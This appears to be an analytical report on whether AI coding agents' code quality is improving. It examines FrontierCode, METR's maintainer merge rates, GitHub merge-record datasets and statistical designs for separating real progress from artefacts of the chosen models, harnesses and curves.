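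Cognition offers the evaluation to all model developers, and the launch post sets no limit on how many unreleased variants a company may test. Publishing only the best variant's score could therefore inflate results here, as it did on Chatbot Arena.

Swyx estimated that a language model judges about 60% of the criteria. The launch post doesn't name that model, so outsiders can't check whether it prefers code written in its own style. Lu and colleagues describe several safeguards. Task authors tried to get deliberately bad code to pass, and valid code that differed from the reference solution to fail. They also wrote four solutions of different quality for each task to check that the scores distinguished them. Cognition claims, based on its own analysis, a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

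Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and trains its own models. A benchmark on which every model scores poorly also supports its argument that coding agents still need a lot of work. But there is little sign that the benchmark favours Cognition's models. One Hacker News reader took the poor launch score of SWE-1.6, an earlier Cognition model, as a sign of honesty, and SWE-2 came last of the six models in the published comparison for version 2.0. SWE-2's third place on version 1.1 is less reassuring, because the company that wrote the test was also developing the model. Its large drop on the new tasks may mean that it suited the old ones unusually well, but Grok, Gemini and Muse also dropped by about 20 points.

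### Had merge quality stalled?

The blogger who read METR's merge rates as showing no improvement extended that claim to March 2026. The FrontierCode series begins with Opus 4.6 in February, so it can't show whether merge quality was flat during 2025. Its best score roughly doubled in four months, which suggests that any stall was over by June 2026. That doubling is based on unofficial scores for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Those scores would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion, but the confirmed scores alone, mostly from late summer, show much less progress.

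Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026) describes a huge acceleration towards December 2025, in the months between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on FrontierCode's third and easiest group of tasks. Many programmers had the same impression at the time. But swyx, who wrote the account, had been looking for such a jump in the data, and he gives no scores. The easiest tasks are also the least informative about the strongest models of 2026, since Opus 4.8 already scored about 87% on them at launch.

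A model can also score higher on FrontierCode without writing better-quality code, by solving more of the problems, because many blockers test whether the code works. METR could separate correctness from quality because it had a test result and a maintainer's verdict for the same submissions. Neither of FrontierCode's two measures isolates correctness, so they can't show whether merge rates are still rising more slowly than test pass rates.

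It would be tempting to extend METR's series with FrontierCode scores. METR's five models had an average corrected merge rate of about 33%, and Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main at launch, which looks like no progress. On Extended it scored 51.8%, which looks like a large improvement. Both comparisons are meaningless because the two studies measured different things:

| | METR | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|
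| Tasks | Mostly small repairs from SWE-bench Verified | Harder tasks that maintainers selected and wrote |
| Judge | Maintainers reading each submission | Fixed criteria, which software and a language model apply |
| Tests written by the agent | Maintainers overlooked missing tests | Part of the grading |
| Project guidelines | Not in the prompt | In the prompt |
| Correction for strict reviewers | Golden baseline of 68% | None |
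| Harness | Epoch AI's common harness | Mostly native harnesses |
| Runs | One per issue | Five per task, at the best effort setting |

Connecting METR's scale to FrontierCode's would require several models with scores from both studies, covering a wide range of ability. Running just one of METR's models on FrontierCode would not be enough, because scores can shift by different amounts for different models. FrontierCode's change from version 1.1 to 2.0 lowered some models' scores by almost three times as much as others', even though Cognition designed both versions. It would be simpler to extend METR's series by having maintainers review newer models' code for the original 95 issues, although contamination might by then have inflated the results.

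## Do merge records from working repositories show the same trend?

Merge records mostly show no clear trend. In the large GitHub datasets, most agents' acceptance rates stayed roughly level during 2025. At a company whose developers doubled their output with AI tools, the merge rate fell by a few percentage points. But we can't tell from these records whether models' code became more acceptable, because the tasks, the reviewers and the mix of agents changed along with the models.

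### What a merge record contains

METR's maintainers judged code that no person had edited, on issues that METR had chosen. In a working repository, a developer decides which tasks to give an agent, can throw away bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and can edit the code before or after opening a pull request. The merge record shows only whether the final code was merged.

Agents also open pull requests at different stages. According to LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard that tracks public pull requests, OpenAI's Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work, while GitHub Copilot opens a draft without prior approval. The dashboard gives merge rates of 93.4% for Codex and 77.4% for Copilot, but LogicStar warns against treating such gaps as differences in quality. The rates exclude pull requests that are still open. Counting those as unmerged would lower the rates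 to 86.6% and 62.5% and widen the gap from 16 points to 24.

Acceptance rates also depend heavily on whether revised pull requests count. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests in its sample and 91.0% of those written by people. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, cite that paper's finding that nearly 55% of the agent's pull requests were merged without revision. So only about half met something like METR's standard of merging code as submitted, and some of those may have included a developer's earlier edits.

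A merge doesn't always mean that a second person approved the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.

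### Acceptance by agent and by task

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, the first large collection of agents' pull requests, in July 2025. It contained 456,535 pull requests from five agents, 90% of them from Codex. Popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) expanded the collection to 932,791 pull requests, 33,596 of them from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks).

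Later studies selected pull requests from AIDev in different ways. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) used all 33,596 pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied popular Python repositories and adjusted for differences between them. The newest analysis, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), used a larger AIDev snapshot.

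| Source | Pull requests | Codex | Copilot | Cursor | Devin | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 33,596 | 82.6% | 43.0% | 65.2% | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 71,677 | 82.9% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 7,156, closed and reviewed | 77.9% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 71.9% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | About 9,000, closed, adjusted | 73.5% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 43.0% | 84.3% |

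Copilot's merge rate ranges from 43% to 68%. Its gap with Codex shrinks from 40 points in the full set to 10 in the reviewed set. Adjusting for the repository can also change which agent leads. In the Python data, projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's, but after the adjustment Claude Code led, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The kind of task affects whether a change is accepted about as much as the agent does. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore look better than one that mostly builds features.

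### How the mix of agents can create a trend

An overall merge rate is an average of the agents' rates, weighted by how many pull requests each one opens. Suppose projects always merge 80% of agent A's pull requests and 50% of agent B's. If B's share of all pull requests grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate changes as follows:

before: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

after: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

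The overall rate falls by 12 points although neither agent has changed. If both agents had improved by five points over the same period, the overall rate would still have fallen, to 67%.

Something similar happened in AIDev, where the overall merge rate fell from 71.5% in the set of 33,596 pull requests to 67.6% in the larger, later snapshot, although four of the five agents in both sets had higher rates in the later one. Codex's share of pull requests dropped from 65% to 50%, while Copilot's grew from 15% to 33%. With the earlier merge rates and the later mix of agents, the overall rate would have been about 65%, so the change in mix more than accounts for the fall. The two sets overlap and cover different repositories, so this isn't a clean measurement of change over time.

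The mix of agents can also reverse a comparison. Yu and colleagues compared pull requests with and without a co-author trailer, a line in a commit that credits a second author. Projects merged those with the trailer 21.8 percentage points less often. When the researchers excluded Codex, which rarely adds the trailer and has a high merge rate, projects merged those with the trailer 23.7 points more often. Much of this remaining difference came from Copilot, whose pull requests without the trailer were mostly single-commit drafts. Among Copilot's pull requests with several commits, the difference disappeared.

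The mix of agents in a dataset depends on how researchers identify them. The 2025 AIDev dataset has about 270 times as many pull requests from Codex as from Claude Code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted signatures in commits instead, and found 850,157 commits from Claude Code and only 843 from Codex in data up to November 2025. Claude Code often signs its commits, while researchers usually recognise Codex by the name of its branch.

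### Did any agent's acceptance rate rise?

Pinna and colleagues fitted a line to each agent's weekly acceptance rate. Only Devin's rose consistently, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, or 0.77 points per week. That is 40 points per year, more than three times the rise in METR's raw merge rates. A shift to easier types of task doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the share of Devin's tasks that were feature work grew by almost 10 points between the early and late weeks. Better models, more experienced users or more receptive projects could each have contributed.

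The other agents' rates were stable, but most had only 11 to 13 weeks of data. Codex had about 167 reviewed pull requests a week for 12 weeks. Even if each pull request were an independent test, the slope of Codex's rate would have a standard error of about 14 points per year, roughly the same as for METR's four models from February 2025 on. A real rise of 18 points per year could easily have gone undetected.

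Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. The adjusted merge rates for agent pull requests were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no statistically significant differences, while the rate for people's pull requests stayed near 85%. Claude Code, Copilot and Devin had higher rates in the last period than in the first, but Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the last period. The periods cover different dates in different repositories, and one project's last period may have ended before another's first agent pull request. The four rates therefore reflect how projects' experience with agents develops more than how models improve.

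Neither study can plot acceptance against model release dates the way METR did, because AIDev identifies the product that opened a pull request, not the model, and a product such as Claude Code runs different models over time. The newest of these analyses also stop in October or November 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

### One company's output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a private, mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

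Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3, so a change in personnel doesn't explain the rise. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. If those rates apply to the same months as the output figures, each active developer's merged pull requests doubled from about 19 to 38 a month, while unmerged ones more than tripled, from about 2 to 7. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly.

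These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The extra pull requests were not simply rejected, and developers did not revert a growing share of them. But a steady revert share still means more reverts as volume grows, and many defects never lead to a revert.

A nearly flat merge rate can also hide changes that offset each other. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If developers used better models to attempt larger changes, the merge rate could stay level while the models improved. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Less careful review could have kept the merge rate level while the code got worse. He and colleagues therefore warn that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the review process has changed.

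They also tried to link the increase in output to the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, and its estimated effect was as large as those of the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

### How much work do the merged changes contain?

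Epoch AI measured the size of merged work instead of the chance of merging. It studied 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository where OpenAI develops its Codex agent. Three language models read a description and a sample of each change, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each change and added up the hours for each day on which one of 41 core contributors worked.

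| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI highlights the rise from 2% to 8% in the last column, but the 2% represents only two contributor-days. The increase from about 1% in the second half of 2025 to 8% is better supported. It came in early 2026, after METR's merge-rate series ended.

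Before calculating these shares, Epoch AI removed six pull requests that imported code from elsewhere or restored reverted code. Removing them did not change the trend, which is unsurprising because a huge import in a single commit can push only one contributor-day over the threshold. By contrast, one of METR's five models can completely change the slope.

The scale of the judges' estimates is a bigger source of uncertainty. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the share of days above 24 hours could be quite different with another judge. The rise in that share is more trustworthy than its level because the same judges assessed every quarter. The estimates are also an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Because the study includes only merged work, it can't show whether agents'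 success rate improved.

### Which way the biases point

Acceptance can rise even if models don't improve, because developers learn which tasks suit an agent and reviewers may check less. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human review comments per line of code fell over time. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests became less likely to be merged without review, and that the median project merged almost none that way.

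Projects that reject most agent pull requests may also stop receiving them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that repositories which had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, compared with 84% in those that had merged over 90%. If the first group dropped out of a dataset, the overall acceptance rate would rise.

Other biases pull the trend down. Developers may give better agents harder tasks, and agents that open unapproved drafts may account for a growing share of pull requests. Agents may also spread into popular projects, where LogicStar finds that their merge rates are lower. Counting open pull requests as unmerged lowers the merge rate most in the latest months, because reviewers have had less time to decide. We don't know the size of these effects, so we can't say whether a flat merge rate understates or overstates progress.

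Merge records are much better evidence of how much agent-written code enters real projects, how much review it gets and what happens to it afterwards. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 repositories for a year after May 2025. Later changes replaced agents' code about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' code. Maintainers' merge decisions could not have shown this difference because the corrections came later.

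## How can real progress be told from an artefact of a few systems?

A trend is more likely to reflect real progress if it survives reasonable changes to the models, the harness, the benchmark and the curve. Analysts can test the effect of many of these changes with existing data. METR's merge-based time horizons fail one of the simplest tests, because they stop rising when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, and reanalysing the same five models cannot resolve the problem. Finding out whether merge rates have risen since early 2025 would take about 16 models and roughly 800 hours of maintainers' time.

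### Six checks on a trend

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the inclusion rule before seeing the scores | Models or dates chosen to suit a conclusion | A poor rule, applied consistently |
| Refit without each model and each developer | A trend that depends on one model or company | Two unusual models that hide each other's influence |
| Report the result under every reasonable rule | A result that depends on the analyst's choices | Choices that nobody thought to vary |
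| Compare models in pairs on the same tasks | Gaps that the luck of the task sample could explain | A task set or harness that suits one model |
| Rerun old models whenever the harness changes | Jumps that come from the new harness | A harness that has favoured newer models all along |
| Repeat on an independent benchmark | Contamination or faulty tests in one benchmark | Faults that both benchmarks share |

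The plan should fix the analysis as well as the list of models. Epoch AI, for example, decided in advance to judge its curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, so it couldn't switch to whichever period favoured a particular curve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered several predictions before collecting data. The results contradicted one of these, that harnesses would matter less for stronger models. Starace also listed every departure from the plan, such as turning off the models' reasoning to control costs.

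One way to check a trend is to refit it without each developer in turn, but METR's merge-rate data include only four Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5. Leaving out Anthropic leaves one model and no trend to fit, so the data can't show whether the trend extends beyond one company.

A trend can change little when any one model or benchmark is removed and still be imprecise. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its doubling time passed this check, but in a variant with extra multi-step tasks, the doubling time was 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612 days.

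Resampling the models gives an interval that includes the differences between them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this 10,000 times for METR's time horizons. Its intervals leave out the uncertainty in each model's horizon, while METR's merge-rate intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models. A complete interval requires resampling the models and then the tasks. With METR's five models, it would be very unstable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be missing from (4/5)⁵, or 33%, of the samples.

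*TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about research experiments, is a good example of reporting every rule. Its main estimate of one doubling time was 13.5 months, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 9.5 to 22.3 months. When the method was varied, the median stayed between 11.9 and 14.7 months, so chance mattered more than the analysts' choices. Another of its measures changes pace partway through, and *TasteVal* chose the date of that change separately in each of 1,000 random draws. The Entropic Thoughts post should have included a similar safeguard for the jump that its author placed by eye.

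Comparing models on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 54, neither solves 26, only the newer model solves 14, and only the older one solves 6. The newer model leads by 68% to 60%. If each model had attempted a separate sample of 100 tasks with the same scores, the standard error of that 8-point lead would be 6.8 points. Because they attempted the same tasks, the 80 shared outcomes cancel out, and the standard error is √(20 − 8²/100) / 100, or 4.4 points. The lead is still less than two standard errors.

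A second benchmark is useful only if it is independent of the first. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it declared SWE-bench Verified contaminated, but both use public repositories, so models may have seen the solutions to either. The effect of a harness may also differ between benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 results from safety tests. It found that the interaction between harness and benchmark explained about three times as much variation as the harness alone, although both shares were small.

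### Running every model in every harness

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks, preferably several times. Because each harness runs the same models, a difference between two harnesses' averages can't be due to one having stronger models. Comparing the individual pairings shows whether a harness helps some models more than others, and repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance. If each model runs only in its native harness, an analyst can't separate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction.

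Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. With three attempts at each task, the plan came to 6,255 runs. One harness was ReAct, another had separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. A statistical test confirmed that the harness effect differed between models.

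The experiment also shows how a crossed design can go wrong. Only 5,907 runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty level were incomplete. The main cause was a software fault that mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate harnesses. Opus 4.7's gap on the harder tasks is 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers and 28 if the analysis excludes the affected runs. Contrary to the plan, ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so part of its effect may come from the tools. Starace reported the results under three treatments of the missing runs, so readers can see how much the fault matters.

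### A model with a term for each source of variation

A mixed-effects model can estimate all these parts together. For model i in harness j on task k, it is

log-odds of success = a + b × tᵢ + mᵢ + hⱼ + cᵢⱼ + dₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The starting level |
| b × tᵢ | The trend, where tᵢ is the release date in years and b is the yearly rise |
| mᵢ | How far the model lies above or below the trend |
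| hⱼ | How much the harness helps models in general |
| cᵢⱼ | The interaction, or how well this model suits this harness |
| dₖ | How easy the task is |

The name refers to a mixture of fixed and random effects. The slope b is a fixed effect, a single number to estimate. The model and task terms are random effects, which means the analyst treats the models and tasks as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies.

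The term mᵢ matters most for judging a trend. Without it, the calculation treats five models' attempts at 95 tasks as 475 independent pieces of evidence about the slope. But one model's 95 attempts all reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, so for the slope they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The task term keeps a model from looking better just because it attempted easier tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses such a term to compare how many tokens successive generations of models need for the same task. Any measure of difficulty it uses excludes the results of the model under study, because that model's successes would make its tasks look easier.

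Other questions need extra terms. An interaction between release date and harness tests whether the trend is steeper in one harness than in another. A term for each reviewer accounts for some maintainers being stricter than others, and a term for each developer accounts for lasting differences between companies. Each addition needs more data, and METR's five models in one harness don't provide enough even for the basic version.

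The slope b is in log-odds, so it needs converting before anyone compares it with METR's percentage points.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more models

The uncertainty in a slope has two sources. Let s² be the sampling variance of a model's score, which comes from testing it on a limited number of tasks, and τ² the variance of the models' true abilities around the trend. Then

variance of the slope ≈ (s² + τ²) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

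Adding tasks reduces only s², while adding models or choosing them from a longer period increases the sum in the denominator and so reduces the whole expression.

For METR's corrected merge rates, s is about 6.3 points and the sum of squared date distances is 1.00. If models also scatter around the trend by 6 points, the slope has a variance of 39.7 + 36 = 75.7 and a standard error of 8.7 points per year. The table shows how other designs would change the standard error.

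| Design | Standard error (points per year) |
|---|---|
| 5 models, 95 tasks | 8.7 |
| 5 models, 950 tasks | 6.3 |
| 5 models, unlimited tasks | 6.0 |
| 10 models, 95 tasks, same period | 6.2 |
| 20 models, 95 tasks, same period | 4.4 |
| 5 models, 95 tasks, twice the period | 4.4 |

Doubling the number of models helps slightly more than using ten times as many tasks, and needs only a fifth as many runs. Doubling the period helps even more, though a straight line is less likely to fit the longer period well.

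More models also make it possible to measure the scatter, which is assumed in the table. With five models, the true scatter around the line could be from about half to almost four times the estimate. With 16 models, that range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.6 times. These benefits depend on the models being reasonably independent. Ten effort settings of one model add very little, because they share training and a release date.

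Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for rankings. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The main obstacle was that each benchmark used so few harnesses. A model that happens to suit its harness keeps that advantage however many tasks it attempts, but testing it in several harnesses averages the advantage out.

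### How much depends on the choice of curve

Even with enough models, an analyst has to choose the shape of the trend line. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post, fitted four curves to the time-horizon data using a method that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. The curves predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% chance of success on very long tasks.

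| Curve for the logarithm of the time horizon | Tasks that take a person a month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

In a comment on the post, a METR researcher pointed out that the data go back to 2019 and predicted that some of the curves would fit the earlier years badly. The blogger then added the older models, and the curves' scores moved even closer together, but all four smooth curves fit poorly around a kink in the longer series. The post's main data begin near that kink, so its results don't contradict Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

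Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They found that the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, had passed on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But this comparison favours the S-curve, which was fitted to minimise that same error, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

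Later measurements count against that S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be below about 4.6 hours. On METR's newer tasks, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer, the ceiling should be below about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within days of the paper, and METR's central estimate of its horizon was 12 hours, although the wide interval around that estimate starts at 5.3 hours. The three researchers had said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

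The horizons depend on another curve, which relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much this and other assumptions matter. It had just corrected a penalty in its method that mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow and lengthened the strongest models' horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

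| Change in assumptions | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% shorter |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% shorter |
| Using only private tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually 5 to 10% different for other models |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

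The estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive because the model is close to the limit of METR's tasks. When METR recalculated the estimate as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

These changes affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The penalty had lengthened the newest models' horizons most, which also made the trend too steep. Over two years of growth at that rate, the error in its slope would be at most about 5%.

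Estimates for higher success rates are much less certain. According to the blog post, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, while a statistician who works with METR commented that his own model gave recent 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites a preprint by Mahendrakar that compares three explanations of why agents fail. According to the preprint's title, the 50% trend hardly depends on which explanation is right, but every forecast for high reliability depends on it.

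Analysts can describe past progress without choosing a single curve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of workers' ratings of AI output, fits a linear trend in release dates and then repeats the analysis for each quarter. The quarterly version is less precise, but it can reveal a slowdown that a straight line would hide.

Time horizons still grow rapidly in all these reanalyses. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method didn't create the growth. A straight-line fit in the blog post gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for the newer data (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. The data don't support an exact horizon for the strongest models or a confident forecast several years ahead.

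### A study that could settle the merge-rate dispute

The dispute over merge rates is about whether they have risen since early 2025 and whether they have risen more slowly than test pass rates. A study could answer both questions by testing four models from each of four developers, released at even intervals between February 2025 and September 2026. The rule for choosing models should be based on tier and release date, not on any scores.

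| | METR's study | Proposed study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 16 |
| Tasks | 95 old issues from 3 projects | 100 recent issues from 10 projects |
| Harnesses | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewers | 4 | 20, two for each project |
| Human baseline | 47 final versions | 100 final versions and 100 first drafts |
| Reviews | 343 | About 1,640 |
| Review time, at 30 minutes each | About 170 hours | About 820 hours |

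The tasks should be issues that the projects fixed after the newest model's training ended, so that no model could have learned the solutions. Recent code also works with the projects' automatic tests and style checks, which METR's maintainers had to do without. However, older models know less about the latest versions of each project, which could make the trend slightly too steep. The tasks should be harder than most of SWE-bench Verified, where the best models have little room to improve, and the researchers should select them without looking at the 16 models' results.

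Each model would attempt every issue once, using one common harness for a random half of the issues and a second for the rest. The agents should receive the project's guidelines and instructions to write tests, because a maintainer would expect code to follow the guidelines and come with tests.

To keep the review blind, the researchers would remove signatures and other signs of authorship, and exclude maintainers who had worked on the original fix. After each verdict, the maintainer would guess whether a person or a model had written the code. If the guesses were much better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

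As a human baseline, maintainers would review both the first draft and the final version of each human fix. A project's pull-request history often preserves the first draft, which is a fairer comparison than METR's baseline because, like the agents' fixes, it was written without feedback.

METR warns that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more code, so they should review all 16 models' submissions over the same few weeks, in random order. Assigning two maintainers to each project, and having both review some of the same submissions, would help distinguish differences between projects from differences between maintainers.

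The design would require 1,640 reviews if 70% of the 1,600 submissions from the 16 models passed the tests. Maintainers would review the 1,120 passing submissions, a fifth of the 480 failures (96) to check the grader, and the 200 human versions. A second maintainer would also review a fifth of the passing submissions (224). At an assumed 30 minutes per review, this would take each maintainer about 41 hours, though more difficult changes could easily take longer.

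With evenly spaced releases, the squared date distances would add up to about 3.8, compared with 0.20 for METR's four models from February 2025 on. If maintainers accepted 35% of submissions before correction and the models scattered around the trend by 6 points, the standard error of the corrected merge slope would be about 5 points per year, compared with 19 for METR's four. A true rise of 18 points per year would then produce a significant result about 95% of the time, and an estimate of zero would rule out a rise of more than about 10 points per year.

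Answering the second question requires comparing pass rates and merge rates for the same submissions. If the gap between the two rates varied by another 4 points from model to model, the difference in their slopes would have a standard error of about 3.5 points per year. A difference as large as METR's 9.6 points per year would then be clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Cheaper designs

Testing every model in every harness may take too much work, and the results may go out of date too quickly. Sixteen models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks, would need 24,000 runs. If 70% of them passed, reviewing each passing run for half an hour would take 8,400 hours. New models and harnesses would appear before the maintainers had finished.

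The proposed study avoids most of that cost by running each model on each task in only one of two harnesses. Each model is still tested in both harnesses, on different tasks, but the study estimates the interaction between model and harness less precisely than a full crossing would.

Evaluators can also leave out many pairings of model and harness. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge and colleagues analysed 38 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with an average of about three harnesses each. Their estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from the common harness Terminus-2 alone. This is encouraging, but the full data included the Terminus-2 results, so some agreement was inevitable. Ge and colleagues suggest that the small number of harnesses per model may also help explain the high correlation.

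The remaining pairings must still connect all the models through shared harnesses. If one group of models runs only in Claude Code and another only in Codex, researchers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the harnesses. Hardy and colleagues warn that statistical assumptions can produce an estimate from such unconnected data but can't replace the missing evidence.

Using fewer tasks from more benchmarks can also save money. Running the full set of nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied cost more than $47,000. They project that a balanced selection of tasks could rank models about as reliably for $19,000. Using only about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, with a somewhat lower reliability of 0.71. These projections apply to rankings across many kinds of work, so a study of how fast coding ability improves would need its own calculation.

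To keep a trend up to date, an evaluator can rerun a few anchor models, such as one old, one recent and one in between, whenever the harness changes. If all three scores rise by the same amount, the new harness has probably changed the trend's level but not its slope. If the newest anchor gains most, the evaluator needs to rerun more models before extending the trend line. Rerunning three anchors won't show whether the harness suits one particular new model.

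Evaluators should save every submission, because developers eventually withdraw old models. Maintainers could then review a sample of old submissions alongside new ones to check whether their own standards had changed. FrontierCode could also run a few older and newer models both in a common harness and in their native ones.
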